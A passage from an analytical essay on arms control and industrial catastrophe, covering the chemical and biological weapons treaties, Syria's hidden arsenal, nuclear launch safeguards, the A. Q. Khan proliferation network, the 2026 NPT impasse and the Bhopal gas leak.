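| Iraq against an American-led coalition, 1991 | Yes, and with nuclear weapons | Iraq held back |

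Five of the six cases fit the idea that fear of retaliation restrains governments. But the table lists only wars in which somebody used gas or had an obvious temptation to use it. In many wars since 1945, one side had gas, or could easily have made it, and the other side had no way to retaliate. Fear of retaliation can't explain why lethal gas was used in so few of these wars.

Either the norm against chemical weapons or their low military value could explain why most governments have not used them, and the two are hard to separate. Officers who think a weapon is disgraceful will not train with it or plan around it, so it remains clumsy. But gas is still effective against people who have no masks, such as poorly equipped soldiers or families sheltering in cellars. These people are also the least able to retaliate, so the norm is often their only protection. It seems to have restrained most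 governments, but it did not stop Iraq from gassing Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them. Zanders points out that each state commits itself "never under any circumstances" to break the ban, so another country's violation no longer excuses its own. The Convention also deals with Viviani's difficulty about commercial chemicals by counting any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine to treat water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

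A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has thirty days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them. It must then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, watch and measure. The inspectors also make routine visits to commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, to check that the amounts match what was declared.

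If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may be reluctant to reveal their intelligence, to be wrong in public or to invite a demand in return.

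The Convention let inspectors investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons but gave them no clear mandate for attribution, which means identifying who was responsible. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations identified those responsible for attacks in Syria from 2015, until Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the member states voted to give the OPCW its own attribution team.

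The Convention now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Eight countries declared chemical weapons stocks totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish destroying its share, in July 2023. The destruction of these stocks is the best evidence that the treaty works, because inspectors watched it and because the two largest owners, Russia and the United States, had built their arsenals for use against each other.

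Inspectors can certify the destruction only of weapons that a state declares. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to try to kill a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died of the poison. Russia denies responsibility.

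### Syria's false declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement and blamed the rebels. The United States threatened airstrikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks to avert them.

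By then, ordinary weapons had killed most of the war's roughly 100,000 dead without provoking any such threat. Assad faced one because he had broken a norm that other governments cared about. The norm therefore affected how they responded, though enforcing it required American air power.

In 2014, ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria during its civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the removed chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. But the inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration of its weapons programme as complete. They raised 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of possible warfare agents, and resolved only seven.

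Investigators blamed Syrian government forces for further attacks, with sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun the following month, and with chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma that April. The United States responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with airstrikes, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

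These later attacks were much smaller than the one on Ghouta. The sarin at Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably helped keep the attacks small, though fear of further airstrikes may also have contributed. Inspectors could not have removed chlorine as well, because every country needs it.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency, reports that the bombs were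 the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and the rockets the type fired at Ghouta. The new government has good reason to publicise its predecessor's crimes, but the OPCW confirms the find itself. A British diplomat told the Security Council that the find disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

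In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, rewarding cooperation more than completed work. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all of the Council's 2020 demands first, but in November 2025 the member states allowed the Council to judge by progress instead. In May 2026 the OPCW still reported that Syria had completed none of the demands. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. ThePrint says these weapons belong to a class that covers unfilled munitions and related equipment, so we can infer little from the number of bombs about how much poison remains.

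The search for chemical weapons in Syria continues. Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026 that an OPCW team had identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons early that month. The OPCW also describes a Syrian army investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. Islamic State has also used chemical weapons in Syria, so a private group could still obtain an old government stock.

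For a decade, inspectors knew from measurements and interviews that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false, but they could do very little about it. They found the hidden bombs only after a civil war had removed the people who hid them.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were its depositaries, which keep the official text and record who has joined.

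The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme just as the treaty came into force. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian drug business. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons while the rest of the world was working to eradicate smallpox. Soviet officials agreed to the ban while overseeing the programme, so they broke it deliberately. Many of the people working under them believed, or had heard from their superiors, that the Americans were cheating too.

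On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American intelligence officials suspected the laboratory, but outsiders had no right to inspect it and could not settle the question. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons.

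Meselson was able to check in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak.

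A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones. A chemical arsenal runs to tonnes of material, which inspectors can weigh and compare with factory records. Bacteria multiply, so a government can destroy all but one vial of its stock before an inspection and regrow the rest afterwards. It can also switch the same tanks between vaccine and weapons production from one month to the next.

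Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The three countries then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

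From 1995 the members of the Convention negotiated a protocol under which they would declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection is sound for a small hidden laboratory but weaker for a programme as large as Biopreparat, which had factories and thousands of employees. Their purpose would have been much harder to hide from regular inspectors than from satellites.

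After the American rejection, the members held no formal talks on verification for two decades. In December 2022 they set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, according to a US government statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group can act only by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. As of 2026, the Convention still has no inspectors. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, due by 2027.

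### Whether a broken norm still restrains anyone

The norm against chemical weapons is under greater pressure than at any time since the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed, according to the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, delivered in November 2026. Britain accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020 and says it very probably killed him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Britain also endorses a Ukrainian report that Russian troops use riot control agents on the battlefield. Police may use such chemicals, but the Convention bans them as a method of warfare. Britain warned in an earlier statement that violations without consequences would encourage others, and it sees the growing number of allegations elsewhere, including in Sudan, as a sign of this.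 Britain is not a neutral source, since it supports Ukraine against Russia, and nobody has yet substantiated the allegations about Sudan.

The penalties look light. The European Union has frozen the assets of 31 people and six organisations over chemical weapons, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026). The 31 people also can't enter the EU. An official who takes orders from a president may barely notice these sanctions. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW years after its worst attacks, and Russia can veto any punishment by the Security Council because it is a permanent member.

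On the other reading, states suffer for these violations because the norm exists. Assad's chemical attacks led to one threatened bombing campaign and two rounds of airstrikes, while his use of shells and bullets had led to neither. Every government accused of breaking these treaties denies it, and denial has practical drawbacks. A state that hides its weapons can train fewer people to use them, has to pay for a cover story and has to worry about another defector like Pasechnik. The weapons also lose much of their value as a threat, because an enemy can't fear an arsenal it doesn't know about. When Syria's new leaders wanted to restore the country's standing, they opened the suspected sites and handed over the files.

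Denial is weak evidence on its own, since governments also deny routine actions. A better test is how other states behave after a violation. If the norm were collapsing, we would expect some of them to leave the Convention, rebuild their stocks or defend gas as a normal weapon. None has left, and none openly claims a right to chemical weapons. After the gas attack at Ypres in 1915, by contrast, the other large armies had their own gas within months. The test isn't conclusive, because a few states might be rearming in secret, as the Soviet Union did. But it suggests that the chemical norm is holding among most governments, even though it fails to protect the people whom a ruthless government decides to gas.

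A chemical weapons ban that most governments obey still protects many people, because each government that complies spares those it might otherwise have attacked. The attack on Halabja, terrible as it was, harmed one town. Obedience by most governments gives much less protection against a contagious disease, since an outbreak started by one violator could spread to other countries. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk does not normally pass from person to person, but the same Soviet programme was also producing smallpox, which does.

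## Unauthorised use and secret spread of nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 had killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year, more than gas killed in all of the First World War. Many later bombs were far more powerful. A government that owns such weapons has to keep its own officers from using one without orders and keep thieves and mutinous units from getting one. It also has to stop its scientists from selling the means of making them, as one Pakistani metallurgist did for more than fifteen years.

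### Two people, screening and coded locks

Armed forces rely first on the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launching follows the same principle. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, which needed two keys to turn at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to work both.

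Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would launch a missile without orders. If the air force pairs officers at random, both members of a pair will be willing in only one case in 100 million. The risk of an unauthorised launch is that low only if an unwilling partner is always awake and ready to object. If one partner in ten is asleep, or would give in to a friend or a threat, the chance that a given officer is willing and meets no resistance is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

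Screening aims to keep away from nuclear weapons any officer willing to use them without authorisation. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists a personnel reliability programme alongside the two-person rule. Commanders and doctors watch for heavy drinking, drug use, debt and mental illness, and take doubtful people off nuclear duty. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American armed forces removed thousands of people a year for such reasons. These checks identify people with visible problems, but would probably miss a calm officer who hid an intention to misuse a weapon.

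A coded lock, called a permissive action link in the United States, keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop anyone who gets past the other two safeguards. A skilled person might have wired around the first locks, so designers placed later ones deep inside the weapon and made some of them disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

The United States adopted the locks mainly because it had stationed bombs with its NATO allies. American law required the bombs to stay in American custody, but in 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airfield where a single young American soldier guarded German aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* gives Agnew's recollection of asking the soldier what he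 would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

Chet Holifield, a congressman who had toured the NATO bases, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody of the nuclear weapons there had been only token. He worried about sabotage in countries with unstable governments and about a "Colonel's Revolt". His concern was plausible. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in April 1961, a French nuclear device was in the Algerian desert awaiting a test. France set it off within days, by some accounts to keep it from the rebels.

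On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes both the order and advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four possible aims for the locks. The easiest was to guard against "an individual psychotic", which Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly did. A lock might also satisfy the legal requirement of American control, or prevent troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle. The hardest aim was to make a bomb useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. No available lock could fully do this, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tampered with it. Wiesner judged the available locks good enough to start with, and expected the whole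 programme to take until August 1964. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's hearing that a device rushed into service could in effect disarm American forces. A nuclear strike might destroy the headquarters that held the codes or cut its communications. Holifield recalled a base that depended on local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. His committee thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships, which no foreign soldier could reach. The Joint Chiefs had earlier reported that custody was satisfactory, according to a National Security Archive briefing that OpEdNews reprinted, and they distrusted anything that could bypass the chain of command.

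The locks spread slowly. In 1974, when NATO members Greece and Turkey came into conflict over Cyprus, the American defence secretary learned that many of the short-range weapons in Europe still had no locks.

### The always/never dilemma

Lemnitzer's objection is an example of what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Each step towards one requirement tends to make the other harder to meet. Sagan (1993) concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that political leaders had asked American commanders to do the impossible.

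Coded locks don't remove this dilemma, because somebody has to hold the code. If the officer beside the weapon has it, the weapon is ready but he can misuse it. Giving the code only to the president prevents that, but an attack on Washington might then leave the weapon unusable. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could keep the code, and that in an emergency it could go to the American custodian in the field, which would restore both the readiness and the risk of misuse that existed before the locks. President Eisenhower had already favoured readiness by authorising some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

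Until 1977, launch crews in the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range missiles and bombers, apparently had everything they needed to unlock Minuteman missiles. Blair (2015), a researcher who had once served on a launch crew, maintained that the unlocking code was eight zeros until that year and that the crews all knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. Blair cited a 1973 manual in which the code switches normally stood at zero, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. His best evidence that crews had the code, whatever its digits, is the command's own history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove it from the underground launch centres so that crews would have to receive it from outside.

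The command made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews to cover more shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty, and a lock had to compensate for having only one officer awake. According to Blair, crews were already napping on duty before this was allowed.

If he is right, Minuteman crews were able to launch without orders for about fifteen years, and none did. The officers' own restraint and the need for a partner to turn the other key must have prevented unauthorised launches in those years, since the locks could not have.

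Adding safeguards also doesn't always improve safety. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan argued that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often share hidden weaknesses, that one failure quickly causes others when the parts are closely connected, and that people with careers and budgets to protect learn badly from near-accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

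Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This is encouraging, but many of the failures that would show how close anyone came are secret. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from equipment faults to deliberate breaches of safety rules.

### Presidents and sole launch authority

Keys, screening and locks restrain subordinates but not a reckless head of state. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Officers check that the order came from the president, but no law gives them or the cabinet a vote on it.

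The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. In August 1945, after the second bomb, President Truman ordered that nobody drop a third without his express permission. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that some people regard the arrangement as the fullest form of civilian control. Its defenders also argue that a president under attack would have little time to respond. A Russian land-based missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could take much less. A president who first had to find and persuade a second official might lose many American missiles on the ground, and an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to strike.

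Critics reply that a president can be drunk, deluded or wrong. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. In 1974, as President Nixon neared resignation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him, though he had no legal power to block one. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but launch crews train to act within minutes and can't judge from underground whether an attack is lawful.

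The argument that there is no time for a second approval is weaker for a first strike than for retaliation, because a president who starts a nuclear war chooses when to start it. Some reformers would therefore require Congress or a second official to approve first use only. A president misled by a false alarm could still order what he believed was retaliation. The change would also weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has relied on to protect some of its allies. Whether the change is worth that loss depends on how likely one thinks a reckless president is. Two-person rules exist because nobody trusts a similar estimate about junior officers.

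### How A. Q. Khan bought and sold nuclear technology

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had much less power than a president, helped three governments with their nuclear programmes. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a firm that helped develop centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can turn natural uranium into bomb material. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen designs and a good idea of which European companies made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

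Khan used European suppliers to build Pakistan's own enrichment plant, then began selling the kinds of goods he had learned to buy. Most centrifuge parts look like ordinary precision-engineered parts, and a workshop can make one without knowing what the whole machine is for. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that the network chose workshops to suit each component. For Libya's order, it hired SCOPE, a Malaysian company, to make thousands of aluminium components of 14 kinds. SCOPE's managers said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

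The main exporting countries already watched sales of sensitive parts through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* explains how Khan's associates got around these checks. They sent goods to places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, with false papers about the final user, and then secretly shipped them on. Germany's strict controls therefore did little if a dealer could order the same part through Dubai.

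Khan made his first large sale in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build machines from the designs, and in 1993 it agreed to buy centrifuges and parts. Libya placed a far larger order in the mid-1990s. The table draws on *AQ Khan Redux?* from RUSI, a British defence institute, and *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* from the Los Angeles Times.

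| Customer | What the network supplied | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Centrifuge designs and samples, later machines and parts | Iran developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of material |
| Libya, from the mid-1990s | About $100 million of technology, including designs for a warhead | Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 |
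| North Korea, around 2000 | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment | North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, using plutonium from its own reactor |

North Korea would probably have had a bomb without Khan, though he helped it start on a second way of making bomb material. He made more difference to Iran, where his technology was the basis for the enrichment plant at Natanz. Egypt, Iraq and Syria reportedly turned down Khan's network.

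Khan seems to have acted for money and from resentment of Western control over nuclear technology. Nothing suggests that he wanted anyone to explode a bomb, so he was more reckless than malicious. It is still unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew. They blamed Khan alone, but he ran a laboratory under military guard and shipped heavy machinery abroad. Laufer (2005) warned in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that outsiders did not know the full extent of what Khan had done.

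### How his network came apart

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by about 2000. On 4 October 2003, Italian authorities in the port of Taranto inspected the BBC China, a German ship carrying cargo from Dubai to Libya, and found centrifuge components (The Washington Times, 2007). Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March. In December it renounced its nuclear programme and handed over evidence of what it had bought. That evidence led investigators to the Malaysian workshop and to the sales to Iran and North Korea.

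Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. President Bush said Musharraf had promised to share what he learned and had given assurances that Pakistan would never again be a source of such technology (Arms Control Association, *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*). But Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan. He spent five years under house arrest, withdrew his confession, and received a state funeral in 2021. Many Pakistanis admired him for giving the country its bomb, so a trial would have been very unpopular.

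His associates fared little worse. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, received a suspended sentence. His partner Gotthard Lerch got five and a half years in Germany, after an earlier trial collapsed. American RadioWorks reported that the Swiss authorities dropped part of their case against Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, who had allegedly organised the Malaysian shipments. The Tinners had also helped the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files. A court eventually sentenced all three without sending any of them back to prison. These cases would do little to deter an engineer considering a similar offer today.

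### What governments changed, and whether it worked

In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which binds every state whether or not it has signed any weapons treaty. Each state must make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must guard the relevant materials and must control exports. The resolution targeted the gap that Khan's dealers had used. But it has no inspectors, and its committee relies mostly on what governments report about themselves.

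Two other measures are often described as responses to Khan, though both began before his exposure. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003, willing countries agree to stop and search suspicious shipments. The Wilson Center credits it with the seizure of the BBC China's cargo, but some officials later described the seizure as a separate operation. The Additional Protocol dates from 1997. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, ask for more information and visit places that a country has not declared. Governments drew it up because inspectors in Iraq had missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. About 140 states now apply it.

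Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, but it is harder to show that these laws reduced the spread of weapons. RUSI observes that in the two decades since, there has been no other network quite like Khan's and no other seizure as important. The controls may be working, or it may be that few people ever had both a complete, tested set of designs and a list of suppliers, as Khan did. Buyers may also no longer need someone like him, since Iran and North Korea went on to develop their own machines.

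In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Laws against private smugglers do little to stop a government from supplying nuclear technology itself.

### Fissile material as a chokepoint

Khan could sell designs and parts, but he is not known to have supplied any customer with enough material for a bomb. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs in nature in usable amounts.

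Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, only about seven are uranium-235, the fissile kind. Enrichment removes the others. To reach 60 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 988 of them, leaving about five. To reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, it has to remove only about four more. Most of the work therefore comes early, and it takes long rows of centrifuges months or years. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

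Fissile material is much easier to control than chlorine or bacteria, partly because few places make it. Civilian power stations can run on uranium enriched far too little for a bomb. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a world where building a bomb doesn't require material that is so hard to get. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which bought a sheep station in Western Australia partly to look for uranium, made no real progress towards a nuclear weapon.

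Someone inside a plant can still steal the finished material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, in amounts small enough to pass as normal losses. The police found it by chance when they arrested some of his neighbours for stealing batteries. He had far less than the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Better accounting would have exposed the theft sooner, with little inconvenience to his honest colleagues.

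The difficulty of getting fissile material probably explains why no private group has a nuclear weapon, but it explains less about why so few governments do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all have enrichment technology, and Japan also owns tonnes of separated plutonium, but none of them has built a bomb. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their attempts under American pressure, and other countries decided that an ally's protection was enough.

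Scarce material and restraint also reinforce each other. A country that starts from nothing needs years to produce enough material for a weapon, which gives inspectors time to notice and other governments time to threaten, bargain or offer protection. Libya spent years and about $100 million on its programme and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave the programme up. Once a government has a large stock of enriched uranium, most of that time is gone, and its neighbours' safety depends on its intentions.

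### The treaty in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) reports that the treaty has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

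In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it, while Iran objected that the conference had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected sites. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The two countries hold about 90 per cent of the world's warheads, which numbered 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

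The treaty's members still support it in public, and a failed conference does not change their duties. Iran is a more serious test. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 (Daily Excelsior, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it*). That amount contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stock since the bombing, and they do not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is.

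Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Iran denies wanting a bomb. In November, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had stopped, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no member may suspend inspections on its own. Both positions have some force. If governments can shut inspectors out whenever they feel threatened, inspection will fail when it matters most. But countries will be slower to open their sites if they think doing so won't protect them from being bombed.

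Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a hardline party argues that the recent wars prove Iran needs nuclear weapons. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, describes the demand as spreading well beyond the hardliners, though he writes for an American institute hostile to the Iranian government. Iran's foreign minister said on 1 November that the country remained a member and kept its commitments. A member can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea tested its first bomb less than four years after announcing its withdrawal.

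## Bhopal and the chemical industry's voluntary safety code

A factory can kill thousands of people even if everyone who runs it only wants to make a profit. Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, central India, began to release methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly poisonous liquid that boils at 39°C. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* puts the release at about 40 tons over 90 minutes. The vapour is heavier than air, so it spread along the ground through crowded settlements near the plant while people slept.

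*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a review of the medical and legal record, describes how such a plant came to operate in a city. Union Carbide India Limited owned the plant. Its American parent company held just over half the shares, and the Indian government held 22 per cent. City planners had zoned the site for light industry, and officials at first approved only the mixing of pesticides from small amounts of imported ingredients. Competition later led the company to make the ingredients on site.

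By 1984 the plant was losing money. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, managers had cut staff, pay, training and the maintenance of safety equipment. Large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store MIC in big tanks.

The managers had received warnings. A leak of another gas killed a worker in 1981, and American inspectors from the parent company listed serious hazards at the plant in 1982. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, published articles predicting a disaster. In September 1984 company inspectors warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the MIC tanks at a sister plant in West Virginia, but nobody passed the warning on to Bhopal. Those who kept cutting costs after such warnings were reckless, though some may have thought the danger was remote.

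### The night of 2–3 December 1984

On the evening of 2 December, water got into tank 610, which held more than 40 tonnes of MIC. Water and MIC react and give off heat, which speeds up the reaction. At about 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure had risen fivefold, but the reading was still within the normal range. Half an hour later workers' eyes began to sting, and they found what looked like a small leak. They had handled leaks before and decided to deal with this one after a tea break. By 12.40 a.m. the pressure was off the scale and the concrete above the tank was cracking. A safety valve opened and sent the gas up a vent pipe about 30 metres high.

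The plant had six safeguards that might have prevented or reduced the release.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, so that a reaction starts slowly | Off since June, with the coolant drained |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators early | Useless, because the uncooled tank was always above the limit |
| Spare tank | Take some of the overheating liquid | Not empty, and nobody used it |
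| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and far too small for this release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water jets | Bring the gas down | Too weak to reach the top of the vent |

Workers sounded the public siren but soon switched it off, and many people learned of the leak only when they woke up choking. Doctors did not know which gas their patients had breathed.

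The six safeguards didn't fail independently of one another. The same managers, trying to save money, had shut down the refrigeration and left the flare tower unrepaired, and some of the other equipment could never have handled a release this large. If the failures had been independent, and each safeguard had been out of order one day in ten, all six would have failed together on one day in a million.

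### Why estimates of the dead differ

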